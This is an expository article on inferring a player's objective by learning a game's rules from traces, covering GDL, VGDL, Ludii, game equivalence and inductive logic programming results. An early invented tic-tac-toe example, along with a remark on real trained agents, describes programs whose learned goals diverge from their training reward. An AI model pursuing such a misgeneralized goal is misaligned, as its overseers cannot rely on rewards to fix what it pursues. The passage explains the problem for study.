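# Inferring an agent's objective by working out the rules of the game it plays

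## What is to be recovered, and from what evidence

To infer an agent's objective from its game, an observer uses the agent's actions to work out the rules it acts under, then uses those rules to determine what counts as success for it. The agent may be a person playing chess or a computer program that learned to play by trial and error. The problem is practical for people who train programs, because they choose what to reward a program for but do not directly choose what it ends up pursuing.

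Someone who has never heard of chess can learn some of its rules by watching two people play. After a few games she knows that the players take turns and that one kind of piece moves only along diagonals. Castling will puzzle her for longer because it is rare. Ludwig Wittgenstein describes such an onlooker, though not of any particular game, in section 54 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He writes that rules may play no part in teaching a game and appear on no list, yet "an observer can read these rules off from the practice of the game". He then asks how the observer tells the players' mistakes from correct play, and answers that mistakes come with characteristic behaviour. For example, when a speaker corrects a slip of the tongue, a listener can often recognise the correction without knowing the language.

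That works well for illegal moves. A player who slides a bishop along a row will hear an objection and take the move back. But a player who leaves her queen open to capture has broken no rule, and the observer can recognize her mistake only by already having some idea of what she wants. In *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, as quoted by Big Think, Richard Feynman compared the world to a chess game played by gods and watched by physicists. He too thought the rules of chess were much easier to learn than the reason for a given move. Chess programs are harder to interpret because they don't visibly react to their mistakes.

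### The parts of a game

A game has a starting state, legal moves, transitions from one state to the next, endings, and payoffs. In tic-tac-toe, the starting state is an empty grid of nine cells with X to move. A legal move puts the mover's mark in an empty cell, and the transition adds that mark and passes the turn. Play ends when a player has three marks in a line or when the grid is full. The payoffs are 1 for the player with the line and −1 for the other, or 0 for both if there is no line. The win condition is the part of the rules that determines which final states are wins, and for whom. In tic-tac-toe, a player wins by having three marks in any of eight lines: three rows, three columns and two diagonals.

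The game is small enough that all its positions can be counted. Play can reach 5,478, of which 958 are final: 626 wins for X, 316 wins for O and 16 draws.

Researchers who automate the learning of rules divide games in nearly the same way. *Inductive general game playing* (Cropper, Evans and Law, 2019) asks a program to learn a game's rules from records of play, and splits each game into four relations: *legal* (which moves a player may make), *next* (what the following state will be), *terminal* (whether play is over) and *goal* (what each player scores). Despite its name, *goal* holds only scores, not what any player is trying to do. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) represents the parts of a game as functions in a program. One function returns each player's payoff at a final state, and another returns what each player can see, which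 matters in poker but not in tic-tac-toe. The language used to write the rules affects what a learner can find, but the parts stay the same.

Not everything that people call a game has a winner. In section 66 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein gives the examples of ring-a-ring-a-roses and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it again. An observer who looks for a win condition is therefore assuming that the game has one.

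The payoffs can also vary while every other rule stays fixed. Misère tic-tac-toe has the same grid, moves, transitions and endings as the ordinary game, but the signs of the payoffs are reversed, so a player who completes a line loses. An observer could therefore learn every other rule, including that a line ends play, and still not know whether completing a line wins or loses the game.

A trace is the sequence of states and moves in one play of a game, with or without the result. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026) gives an example from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The trace starts with a grid of words (wall, box, hole, avatar), followed by a move such as "Down", then the grid after that move, and so on.

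A payoff label is a record, given to the learner as data, of who won or how many points a player received. In one round of Cropper and colleagues' version of rock paper scissors, player 1 shows stone, player 2 shows paper, and the data record that player 1's score stays at 0 and player 2's rises to 1. The learner has to work out what wins, loses and draws, but the data already include the points and who got them.

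A policy is the function from situations to moves that a player follows. Logicians use the word "strategy" for much the same thing. *Logic and Games*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a strategy as a function that assigns a choice to each position where it is the player's turn. Many players don't always make the same move in the same situation, so a policy may instead give each legal move a probability. Either way, a policy fully describes how the player would act, but it doesn't include the payoffs or the player's reasons.

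### Three things that go by the name of objective

Under the official laws of chess, each player's objective is to attack the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move (FIDE, *The Nature and Objectives of the Game of Chess*). This is an example of a rulebook payoff, which is what the official or intended rules of a game reward. A program that learns by trial and error is not given the rulebook. Its builders write a routine that computes a number after each game or move, and training adjusts the program to increase that number. The number the routine actually computes is the training reward. The learned goal is what the trained program then pursues, if it pursues anything, including in situations that never came up in training.

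An invented case shows how all three can differ. A programmer wants a program that plays tic-tac-toe as X, so the rulebook payoff is 1 for completing any of the eight lines. Her scoring routine mistakenly omits the diagonal from top right to bottom left, so the training reward is 1 for seven of the lines and 0 for the eighth. She also starts every training game with an X in the centre and uses an opponent so weak that the program always wins through the centre. After training, the program has a disposition to complete the middle row, the middle column or the other diagonal, but not the four lines along the edges, which it never needed.

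| Line that X could complete | Rulebook payoff | Training reward | Does the program go for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle row | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Top row | 1 | 1 | No |
| Top right to bottom left | 1 | 0 | No |

The program wins all her training games, so nothing looks wrong. But when an opponent takes the centre first and leaves the top row open, the program plays somewhere else. Even then, its goal is open to dispute. It may have the narrow goal of making central lines, or it may have the broad goal of making lines and be bad at noticing them at the edge. Its moves would be the same in either case. Researchers have since found real trained agents whose goals did not match their rewards, and the same dispute arises over those agents.

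Philosophers have drawn a similar division for games between people. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, sorts the possible rules of baseball into four kinds: those that fix how the score changes with what the players do, those that fix which play is correct, those that direct players to play correctly, and those that direct them to try to move the score in a certain direction. The first two kinds are constitutive rules, which work like definitions, and the last two are regulative, like "Keep left!". *Playing Games, Following Rules, and Linguistic Activity* adds that the constitutive rules are essential to a game, while the directive "Win!" is essential only to playing it. Ridge (2021), however, finds it plausible that goals, along with rules, partly constitute the game. Separating the game from the directive to win is safer for an observer, because it reminds her that she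 could have all the rules right and still be wrong about what the player is trying to achieve.

Lewis also considers a rival account on which the score is, by definition, whatever some scoreboard shows. On that account the scoreboard cannot be wrong, though its relation to the play can be abnormal and unwanted. Lewis was writing about baseball and conversation, but the analogy with training is close. The programmer's scoring routine is a faulty scoreboard, and it is the only one that ever affected the program.

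The same article on rules and playing describes a case that is a problem for anyone who infers goals from success. A character who knows nothing about a game happens, through a series of lucky accidents, to do exactly what its rules require. The other characters hail him as a winner, although he was never playing. His trace, labelled as a win, would look like a champion's.

### Four grades of evidence

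Observers differ a good deal in what they have to go on.

**Traces with payoff labels.** The observer sees the play and also learns the result. Such labels are common in experiments. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a language model the transcript of one episode, marked with whether the actions led to success or failure, and asks the model for the hidden rule. It also tells the model not to express uncertainty, so the model must name a single rule even where several fit.

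Whether a record of who won can reveal a game's objective depends on where the record came from. A code listing in *The Othello AI Arena* (2025) counts the pieces at the end of each simulated game and labels the player with more as the winner. The listing also has a flag for whether the lowest score won, but these labels could never set it, because the count already applies the ordinary win condition. Setting the flag would require a result from the game itself.

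**Traces without payoff labels.** The observer sees the states, the moves and where play stopped. She can still learn the legal moves and the transitions, and the endings give her a hint about the payoffs. If play keeps stopping at three in a line, then lines matter somehow, but she has only the players' choices to tell her whether completing one wins or loses. If X completes a line whenever it can, and O blocks X's attempts, that looks like ordinary tic-tac-toe and not the misère game, where completing a line loses.

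**A policy that can be queried.** The observer can set up a position and ask what the player would do there, as often as she likes. This adds no labels, but she is no longer limited to the positions the players happened to reach. This helps a lot when the players are skilled. Two flawless players always draw at both tic-tac-toe and misère tic-tac-toe, so she could watch either game forever without seeing a completed line. If she can query the policy, she can set up a row with two X's and an empty cell and see whether the player puts the third X there. One such query about the top row would have exposed the program in the invented case.

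An observer who has a copy of **the agent's code or weights** (the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network) can run any query she likes and also look for the objective inside. Sometimes she can read it directly, since a hand-written program that searches ahead needs a test for won positions. But an agent may not contain an explicit objective. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions, of which 4,520 are not final, and a table that lists one good move for each of those 4,520 plays perfectly without containing a win condition. The code used to train an agent is a different kind of evidence. In the invented case, it would show the seven rewarded lines, including the bug, but would not reveal the goal the agent learned.

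Many experiments also give the learner information outside these grades. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Murphy (2025) has a language model write a working program from recorded games and a description of the rules in ordinary language. If that description states who wins, the learner doesn't have to infer the win condition. Interpreting any reported success therefore requires knowing what the learner was given at the start.

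### Learning from labels and learning from choices

With payoff labels, finding the win condition is ordinary concept learning. The learner gets examples of final states, each marked as a win, a loss or a draw, and looks for a rule that sorts them correctly. This can be hard. In tic-tac-toe, the rule "whoever moved last wins" is right about 942 of the 958 final positions and fails only on the 16 draws, so a learner whose records include no draws cannot reject it from the labels. A single drawn game refutes it, whether the players were experts or moved at random, because their skill affects which positions turn up but not what the labels mean.

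The learner recovers the labeller's payoff in this way. In the invented case, labels from an honest referee would lead to the eight lines and labels from the training log would lead to seven, but neither set would lead to the three lines that the program goes for. Inferring the player's objective from the win condition also requires assuming that the player is trying to win, and the labels do not contain that information.

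A player's choices are evidence of its objective only under an assumption about how it chooses. Henry Jackman's *Indeterminacy and Assertion* gives an example, adapted from Gerald Massey's argument about translation. If two people appear to be playing chess and trying to win, every move fits equally well with the reading that they are playing "anti-chess", in which the checkmated player wins, and trying to lose.

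The same thing happens in the standard model of an imperfect player. A noisily rational player chooses better moves more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in the value of the move:

P(*a*) = exp(β·*v*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β·*v*(*b*)),

where *v*(*a*) is the payoff the player can expect after move *a*, the sum runs over all legal moves *b*, and β measures how reliably the player picks the better move. Now reverse the sign of every payoff in the game and leave the play as it is. Every expected payoff *v* changes sign too. If β also changes sign, the product β·*v* is what it was before, and so is the probability of every move in every position. A player who seeks a line and a player who hates lines but reliably picks the worse move are the same player as far as any trace can show. If β is zero, all moves are equally likely and the payoffs leave no mark on the play at all. The observer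 gets an answer only because she assumes at the outset that β is positive.

Jackman does not accept that anti-chess is a real alternative. On his account, winning just is the outcome that players of a game try for, and if a whole society tried to do what it called "losing", we should translate their word as "winning". A skilled player may throw a game to avoid the embarrassment of beating his boss, but that makes sense only against a general practice of trying to win, and he has to keep up a pretence. This seems right as a point about the word, and it removes some of the mystery, because both readings agree that each player is trying to checkmate the other. But it still assumes that the players are trying to bring about that outcome and are fairly good at it. Jackman notes that someone who knew how the pieces move and who gets called the winner might still try to lose, to make the game last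 as long as possible, or to leave as few pieces on the board as he could. A weak player with one of these aims may be very hard to distinguish from a weak player who wants checkmate.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour, always relies on some form of the assumption that the agent is trying to win. Its theorems concern how much about the reward function remains undetermined even when that assumption is true. An observer studying a person has other grounds for the assumption, since she knows what people are like and can ask. But when she studies a trained program, she has often set out to learn whether it is trying to win, and at what.

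## Choosing a language for the rules

Before an observer can compare guesses about a game's rules, she needs a notation to write them in. The notation affects how long each guess is and which guesses she is likely to think of. Researchers have designed several notations, mostly so that one program could play many games. The Game Description Language (GDL) has been the academic standard since 2005, as Piette, Soemers and colleagues (2019) note in *Ludii*.

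### Four ways to write down a win

A GDL description is a set of logical rules, and a state of the game is a set of facts, such as "the centre cell contains an x". The rules define most of the game using six reserved predicates.

| Predicate | Meaning | In tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| `init(f)` | Fact f holds at the start | Every cell is blank and X is to move |
| `legal(p, m)` | Player p may make move m | The player to move may mark any blank cell |
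| `does(p, m)` | Player p makes move m now | X marks the centre |
| `next(f)` | Fact f will hold in the next state | The centre contains an x |
| `terminal` | Play is over | There is a line, or no cell is blank |
| `goal(p, n)` | Player p's payoff is n, from 0 to 100 | 100 for a win, 50 for a draw, 0 for a loss |

The line rule and the rules around it need two more predicates: `role` names the players, and `true(f)` means that fact f holds now. In the rules below, `:-` means "if", `&` means "and", and capital letters are variables.

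```
row(R, P)    :- true(cell(R, 1, P)) & true(cell(R, 2, P)) & true(cell(R, 3, P))
column(C, P) :- true(cell(1, C, P)) & true(cell(2, C, P)) & true(cell(3, C, P))
diagonal(P)  :- true(cell(1, 1, P)) & true(cell(2, 2, P)) & true(cell(3, 3, P))
diagonal(P)  :- true(cell(1, 3, P)) & true(cell(2, 2, P)) & true(cell(3, 1, P))
line(P)      :- row(R, P)
line(P)      :- column(C, P)
line(P)      :- diagonal(P)
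goal(x, 100) :- line(x)
```

Whoever wrote the description made up the word `line`, which is not part of GDL, and could replace it with any other word without changing the game. GDL also has no built-in boards or arithmetic, so an author who needs them must define them.

The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) describes two-dimensional arcade games and puzzles in four blocks. The SpriteSet lists the kinds of object and how each behaves. In a version of Pac-Man that *General Video Game Rule Generation* (2019) describes, for example, a ghost's type makes it chase Pac-Man normally but flee after he eats a power pellet. The LevelMapping links the characters in a level's text map to objects. The InteractionSet determines what happens when two objects collide, and the TerminationSet lists the conditions that end the game in a win or a loss.

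*Game Generation via Large Language Models* (2024) gives a maze as an example. When the player's avatar touches a goal object, the InteractionSet removes the object. The TerminationSet counts the goal objects, and the player wins when none are left. Someone who read only the TerminationSet would learn that the goals must disappear, but not that the player has to reach them. Interactions can also change a score, so a VGDL game may have both a win condition and a points total, and a player could care about either.

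*From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* treats VGDL as a causal model, in which the SpriteSet supplies the variables, the LevelMapping the starting conditions and the InteractionSet the laws. The TerminationSet doesn't correspond to any part of this model, which makes sense because a win condition attaches a value to some outcomes but does not make anything move.

Ludii is a system for board games and other traditional games. Its language consists of ludemes, keywords for familiar game ideas such as `Line`, `Mover` and `Win`. *Automatic Generation of Board Game Manuals* (2021) explains that `(if (is Line 3) (result Mover Win))` makes a line of three a win for the player who has just moved. The tic-tac-toe file has no rule for draws. If the board fills up, neither player can move, so both have to pass, and Ludii's default rules declare a draw.

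An ordinary programming language works too. In Python, a game can be an object with four functions: `legal_actions` lists the permitted moves, `apply_action` produces the next state, `is_terminal` checks whether play is over, and `returns` gives each player's payoff. OpenSpiel, a library of games from Google DeepMind, uses these names. The functions correspond to GDL's `legal`, `next`, `terminal` and `goal` relations, which Cropper and colleagues describe as similar functions.

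Reversing the win condition, as in misère tic-tac-toe, takes only a small edit in any of these languages. The VGDL entry below is for the maze and the others are for tic-tac-toe.

| Language | Ordinary win | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GDL | `goal(x, 100) :- line(x)` | `goal(x, 0) :- line(x)` |
| VGDL | `SpriteCounter stype=goal limit=0 win=True` | `win=False` |
| Ludii | `(result Mover Win)` | `(result Mover Loss)` |
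| Python | `return [1, -1]` | `return [-1, 1]` |

Ludii's file for the board game Hex includes the misère version as an option. A more important difference for an observer is that VGDL and Ludii use the same rule to end the game and give the result. GDL and Python separate the two, so an observer who has seen where play stops but not who won can write the rule for ending the game and leave the payoffs unspecified.

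### What a program can work out from the rules

Once a program has a full description of a game, it can learn a good deal about the game without seeing anyone play. Fluxplayer, which won the 2006 world championship for general game-playing programs, uses the `goal` and `terminal` rules to estimate how promising a position is. Haufe, Michulke and colleagues explain the method in *Knowledge-Based General Game Playing*.

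The method replaces true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. A fact that holds now gets more than 0.5, and a fact that does not hold gets less. It gets exactly 1 if it is permanently true and exactly 0 if it can no longer become true. Marks in tic-tac-toe are permanent, so in a row that X is trying to complete, an x counts as 1 and an o counts as 0. Suppose a blank cell counts as 0.4 and the program multiplies the numbers wherever the rule has "and". A row with two x's and a blank then scores 0.4, a row with one x and two blanks scores 0.16, and a row with an o in it scores 0. The program therefore favors nearly complete rows without a separate instruction to do so.

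Multiplication causes trouble in longer rules. If nine facts all hold but each counts as 0.9, their product is only 0.39, which looks false. Fluxplayer therefore keeps any combination of true parts above a fixed threshold. For player *r* in position *z*, the full estimate is

h(*r*, *z*) = Σ *v*·h(*r*, *v*, *z*) / Σ *v*,

where the sums run over the possible payoffs *v*. If the player already meets the condition for payoff *v*, h(*r*, *v*, *z*) is the degree to which "goal(*r*, *v*) or terminal" is true. If not, it is the degree to which "goal(*r*, *v*) and not terminal" is true. The program therefore tries to end the game once it has met its goal and to keep playing until then. In tic-tac-toe the winning condition has a weight of 100/150 and the drawing condition 50/150.

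Fluxplayer can also prove facts about a game, including that marks are permanent. It checks that the fact is true at the start and that no legal move can make it false.

But even a complete description of a game does not reveal what any particular player wants. Fluxplayer seeks high payoffs only because its programmers built it to. A program also needs some assumption about the other players. Strass (2026), in the lecture *Game Description Language*, presents the pessimistic assumption that all the others collude to minimize the program's payoff. This is sensible as a precaution, but it is false in games where everyone gains by cooperating, which GDL can describe.

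### One game with two sets of rules

In another game, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and neither may pick a number that is already gone. The first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. It seems to have little to do with tic-tac-toe until the numbers go into a magic square:

```
8 1 6
3 5 7
4 9 2
```

Every row, column and diagonal of the magic square sums to 15. The University of Kentucky's *Game of Fifteen* lists all the sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 that sum to 15, and they are exactly these eight lines. Picking a number is therefore the same as marking its cell, and reaching 15 is the same as completing a line. The number 5, in the centre, belongs to four winning sets. The even numbers, in the corners, belong to three each, and 1, 3, 7 and 9, in the middle of the edges, belong to two each.

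Suppose the first player picks 5 and the second picks 1. The first picks 8, threatening to win with 2, so the second takes 2. The first then picks 4 and can win with either 3 or 6. On the grid, she has taken the centre and two corners, which gives her a double threat.

An observer who sees the picks 5, 1, 8, 2, 4 cannot tell which game the players have in mind. Watching more games or querying the players' policies will not help, because each position in one game has a counterpart in the other with the same legal moves and payoffs. Mistakes might give her a clue, since only a person picturing a grid could overlook a line because it is diagonal. But that would be evidence about how the player thinks, and the game is the same either way.

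In a larger game, making a line and reaching the magic total are different goals. A four-by-four grid has ten lines. If it holds a magic square of the numbers from 1 to 16, each line sums to 34, but so do 76 other sets of four numbers. A player who had learned to make lines and one who had learned to reach the magic total could play the small game identically but the large one very differently.

Zhang, Liu and Li define game equivalence formally in *Space-Consistent Game Equivalence Detection in General Game Playing*. Two games are equivalent if their players, states and moves can be paired off one to one so that:

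- the starting states match;
- final states match final states;
- a move is legal in one game exactly when its partner is legal in the other;
- matching moves from matching states lead to matching states;
- matching players receive the same payoffs in matching final states.

Tic-tac-toe and the number game pass this test, but tic-tac-toe and misère tic-tac-toe do not. X moves first in both, so X must be paired with X. X wins in 626 final positions of the ordinary game but only 316 of the misère game, so the payoffs cannot match. The definition also treats a game with payoffs of 100, 50 and 0 as different from one with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, though few observers would care about that difference.

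To detect equivalence automatically, Zhang and colleagues first expand each description until no invented words such as `line` remain. X's win condition becomes a list of eight sets of three cells, and "sums to 15" becomes a list of eight sets of three numbers. The two lists differ only in the names of their elements. The researchers' program then searches for a renaming that matches the two games' rules, and uses a logic solver to check that the matched rules agree.

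Descriptions can also differ in ways that never matter in play. GDL describes a tic-tac-toe position using 29 possible facts: three for the contents of each of the nine cells, and two for whose turn it is. These facts can be combined in about 537 million ways, but only 5,478 of the combinations occur in a game. Two descriptions could therefore give different winners for a board with nine x's without affecting play. *Behavioural equivalence of game descriptions* excludes such unreachable states when it compares games. In *Game equivalence and expressive power of game description languages*, Jiang, Perrussel and colleagues develop a related test that two games pass exactly when no GDL formula can distinguish them.

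### Why the shortest rules depend on the language

When several sets of rules fit the evidence, a natural choice is the shortest. Length is also a common measure of how complicated a game is. Cropper and colleagues use the length of a game's official GDL rules to estimate how hard the game is to learn, and note that this assumes those rules are close to the shortest possible.

But the shortest rules in one language may not be the shortest in another. In Ludii, the test for a win at tic-tac-toe is just `(is Line 3)`. In Python, the test for the number game fits on one line:

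```
any(sum(t) == 15 for t in combinations(mine, 3))
```

Python has addition built in but not lines on a grid, so a tic-tac-toe program has to list the eight lines or compute them. Given the same evidence, an observer who prefers short rules would therefore tend to choose tic-tac-toe if she writes in Ludii and the number game if she writes in Python.

Piette and colleagues counted the tokens (words and symbols) that it took to describe real games in GDL, in Ludii and in Regular Boardgames (RBG), a language that describes moves with patterns called regular expressions. These are some of their counts:

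| Game | GDL | RBG | Ludii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 381 | 101 | 24 |
| Connect 4 | 751 | 155 | 29 |
| Gomoku | 514 | 324 | 32 |
| Amazons | 1,158 | 204 | 51 |
| Breakthrough | 670 | 134 | 72 |

The description of Amazons is longer than that of Breakthrough in GDL but shorter in Ludii. Optional variants, which Ludii files often include, may explain some of this reversal. But the order of Connect 4 and Gomoku by length also reverses between GDL and RBG, whose files do not include such options.

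For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of a game's shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. This limit is useful when descriptions are very long, but it is little help for tic-tac-toe, since a translator would be far longer than the 24 tokens needed to describe the game.

A language's ability to express every game doesn't help the learner either. In *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022) prove that Ludii can describe any finite game, even with chance and hidden information. Their construction draws the game's whole tree of possible moves as a board, moves a marker along it, and writes a separate end rule for each endpoint of the tree. Tic-tac-toe would need 255,168 end rules, one for each way the game can be played out. A learner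 that prefers short rules would be very unlikely to choose a game it could describe only in this way.

### Goals as programs

The official rules give every player the same win condition, but people also set their own goals. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues write such goals as small programs that score what happened. They asked people to launch a ball in a simulated world of bins, conveyor belts and portals, and to invent goals for it. One person awarded 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box. The researchers collected 394 goals, used a language model to translate them into programs, and corrected the translations where necessary.

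Each program has two parts. The first part picks out events, using `once` for something that happens at any time during the shot, `at-end` for the state after everything has settled, and `then` for a sequence. The second part counts these events and turns the counts into points. The basket goal uses `at-end` for the ball being in the basket and `once` for the box breaking.

Davidson and colleagues then tested whether a program could infer a person's goal from at least six of their shots. Each test had two to eight candidate goals, all invented for the same level. A shot has a power from 1 to 100 and an angle from 0 to 359 degrees, so there are 36,000 possible shots. For each candidate goal, the program simulated every shot, recorded its score, and shared some of that score with nearby shots so that near misses counted. It turned the results into probabilities with the same kind of exponential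 rule that defines a noisily rational player. It then chose the goal that made the person's actual shots most probable, without favoring simple or common goals in advance.

The program did substantially better than chance for every number of candidates, though Davidson and colleagues call it far from perfect. A single shot provided fairly little information. On goals not used to tune the method, the program assigned the person's actual shot, on average, only about 2.4 times the probability that a blind guess would.

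The program also had advantages that most observers lack. It could simulate the physics exactly, its list of candidate goals always included the true one, and it assumed that people were trying to score well. Participants could choose only measurable goals. Without such a list, an observer would have to search through all the goals the language can express, which Davidson and colleagues leave for future work.

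## Learning the rules from recorded games with logic programs

Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It works naturally with GDL, since a game in that language is already a set of logical rules. The learner receives background facts, positive examples (statements that are true) and negative examples (statements that are false). It then looks for a hypothesis, a set of rules that, combined with the background facts, entails all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. If *B* is the background, *H* is the hypothesis and ⊨ means "entails", the conditions are:

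*B* ∪ *H* ⊨ *e* for every positive example *e*, and *B* ∪ *H* ⊭ *e* for every negative example *e*.

### One round of rock paper scissors

Cropper and colleagues illustrate the task with the round in which player 1 shows stone and player 2 shows paper. The learner sees the following, where `succ(0, 1)` means that 1 comes after 0:

```
Background:  beats(paper, stone)  beats(stone, scissors)  beats(scissors, paper)
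             succ(0, 1)  succ(1, 2)  succ(2, 3)
             true_step(0)  true_score(p1, 0)  true_score(p2, 0)
             does(p1, stone)  does(p2, paper)
Positive:    next_step(1)  next_score(p1, 0)  next_score(p2, 1)
Negative:    next_step(0)  next_step(2)  next_step(3)
             next_score(p1, 1)  next_score(p2, 0)  ... and so on
```

The step counter is the easiest part. The bare statement `next_step(1)` fits this round, but it fails in the next one, when the counter should go to 2, and a single hypothesis has to fit every round in the records. The rule `next_step(N) :- succ(M, N)` is too loose. It entails that the next step is 1, but also that it is 2 and that it is 3, which are negative examples. One more condition fixes it:

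```
next_step(N) :- true_step(M) & succ(M, N)
```

The current step is 0 and only 1 comes after 0, so the rule now entails `next_step(1)` and nothing else. The scores need a rule each for winning, losing and drawing the round:

```
next_score(P, N) :- true_score(P, M) & succ(M, N) & does(P, A) & does(Q, B) & beats(A, B)
next_score(P, N) :- true_score(P, N) & does(P, A) & does(Q, B) & beats(B, A)
next_score(P, N) :- true_score(P, N) & does(P, A) & does(Q, A) & distinct(P, Q)
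```

Paper beats stone, so the winning rule raises player 2's score to 1 and the losing rule keeps player 1's at 0. The drawing rule needs the condition `distinct(P, Q)` because without it, P and Q could be the same player, whose choice always matches itself. The rule would then entail that player 2's score also stays at 0, which is a negative example.

The official rules are tidier because they define the words `wins`, `loses` and `draws` and use them to update the score. The learner does not receive these words, so it would have to invent them to find the official version, a step researchers call predicate invention. ILASP\*, the most successful program that Cropper and colleagues tested, could neither invent words nor use `distinct`. Instead, it wrote the drawing rule twice, once for each player, and its hypothesis was right on every test example.

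There are far too many possible rules to try them all. Popper, a newer program, starts with short hypotheses and moves to longer ones only when the short ones run out, as *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) explains. Each failed hypothesis also lets it skip others. If a rule entails none of the positive examples, no version with extra conditions can either. If a rule entails a negative example, so does every version with fewer conditions.

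Cropper and colleagues' software generates negative examples by listing every statement that could be made about a position and assuming that any missing from the records are false. This is safe for their data because the records list every legal move in every position. But an onlooker at a real game sees only the move the player makes, so the same assumption would lead her to conclude that each position had only one legal move.

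### Earlier systems

Seeing every legal move rather than only the one played makes a large difference. In *Learning Rules of Simplified Boardgames by Observing* (2012), Björnsson measured this difference on Breakthrough, in which players race their pawns to the opponent's back row, and on two variants with checkers pieces and chess pieces.

Björnsson considered logic programming too slow, so his program uses finite automata, which are diagrams of states and arrows that generate strings. It writes each move as a string of steps. For example, (2, 1, e) is a knight's jump two columns to the right and one row up, to an empty square. For each type of piece, the program starts with an automaton that reproduces exactly the recorded moves, then merges states for as long as the result still agrees with the records. Merging lets it generalize. After seeing a piece slide forward one, two, three and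 four squares, it can conclude that the piece slides any distance.

The training games came from players who moved at random. When the records listed all the legal moves, 50 games were enough to learn every piece correctly, and no piece took more than 50 seconds to learn. When they listed only the move played, Björnsson used 1,000 games, which was still not enough for the checkers pieces. For a chess queen, it took about 150 games on average, and up to 448, to get records varied enough to be usable, because some of its moves are rare, such as crossing the whole board diagonally to make a capture.

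Björnsson's program learned from games whose final positions were labeled as a win, tie or loss for the player who had just moved. For each decisive game, it noted which piece had moved last and the square where it had landed. If more than two of these squares were in the same row, the program assumed the whole row was a target unless the game records contradicted this.

The labels added little information, though, because Björnsson considered only games that end when a certain kind of piece reaches a certain square or when a player cannot move, and he stipulated that whoever reaches the square wins. The program had to find the squares. It could not have learned misère Breakthrough, in which reaching the back row loses, because its options included no such game.

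A later system, GRL, extended this method to moves that affect more than one piece, such as castling in chess. It could also learn Amazons, in which a queen moves and then fires an arrow from the square where it lands. Cropper and colleagues point out that GRL did not learn a goal relation. It therefore had no win condition, so it moved at random when people played against it.

The program in Kaiser's *Learning Games from Videos Guided by Descriptive Complexity* (2012) learned win conditions and legal moves from short videos of people moving pieces on a board. Kaiser sorted the videos in advance by what they showed.

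| Game | Videos in all | Won (half by each player) | Nobody has won | Illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 25 | 8 | 17 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 25 | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| Gomoku | 17 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Pawn Whopping | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The program first turned each video into a sequence of positions. To find a win condition, it looked for a simple formula that was true of the winning positions and false of the others. For White in Breakthrough it found

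∃*x* (W(*x*) ∧ ∀*y* ¬C(*x*, *y*)),

where W(*x*) means that a white piece stands on square *x*, and C(*x*, *y*) means that *y* is the next square up the column. In words, there is a white piece with no square above it. The formula for Connect Four says that one can take three steps in the same direction, along a row, a column or a diagonal, and be on a yellow piece the whole way. Learning took 98 seconds for Connect Four and 8 seconds for tic-tac-toe, not counting the time to process the videos.

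These are impressive results from so few games, but the videos were demonstrations rather than ordinary play. In one pair Kaiser shows, the losing position is the winning position with the winning piece removed. The program also started with information about which squares were neighbours in a row, column or diagonal, and its language had an operator for repeating a step a fixed number of times, so a short formula could describe a line of four. Kaiser's program still had less help than an earlier one for tic-tac-toe, which, he notes, needed more than a dozen hand-written rules, including the concept of a line.

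### Fifty games without hints

Logic programming systems were also often given useful concepts in advance. One for chess endgames started with a definition of check, and one for sudoku started with a definition of two cells being in the same row. To test learners without such concepts, Cropper and colleagues took 50 games from the general game playing competition, including checkers, sudoku, Sokoban and the prisoner's dilemma. None of the games was designed for this purpose. For each game, the learner had to find the four relations *goal*, *legal*, *next* and *terminal*, using only basic facts such as what each cell contains.

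Software played each game 1,000 times, for up to 100 steps each time, choosing uniformly at random among the legal moves. It recorded the position, the legal moves, whether play was over, and each player's payoff. Every learning program had 30 minutes to learn each relation.

Most possible statements about a position are false, so a program could score well by rejecting everything. Cropper and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of true statements that the learned rules accept and the percentage of false statements that they reject. Rejecting or accepting everything usually scores 50%. The researchers also counted how often a program's rules were right on every test example, which matters because small errors in a model of a game accumulate as play goes on.

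The table gives the balanced accuracy in percent, followed by the percentage of games in which the method learned the relation perfectly.

| Method | Goal | Legal | Next | Terminal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 82 / 32 | 61 / 16 | 62 / 0 | 53 / 12 | 64 / 15 |
| Similar positions | 92 / 34 | 79 / 22 | 86 / 0 | 64 / 18 | 80 / 19 |
| Aleph | 83 / 32 | 60 / 18 | 59 / 4 | 60 / 16 | 66 / 18 |
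| Metagol | 74 / 48 | 66 / 28 | 60 / 6 | 77 / 52 | 69 / 34 |
| ILASP\* | 92 / 46 | 86 / 44 | 88 / 18 | 80 / 52 | 86 / 40 |

Aleph, Metagol and ILASP\* are logic programming systems. The constant guess accepts any statement that was true in at least half of the training positions, regardless of the current position. The "similar positions" method finds the five recorded positions most similar to the current one and takes a vote among them.

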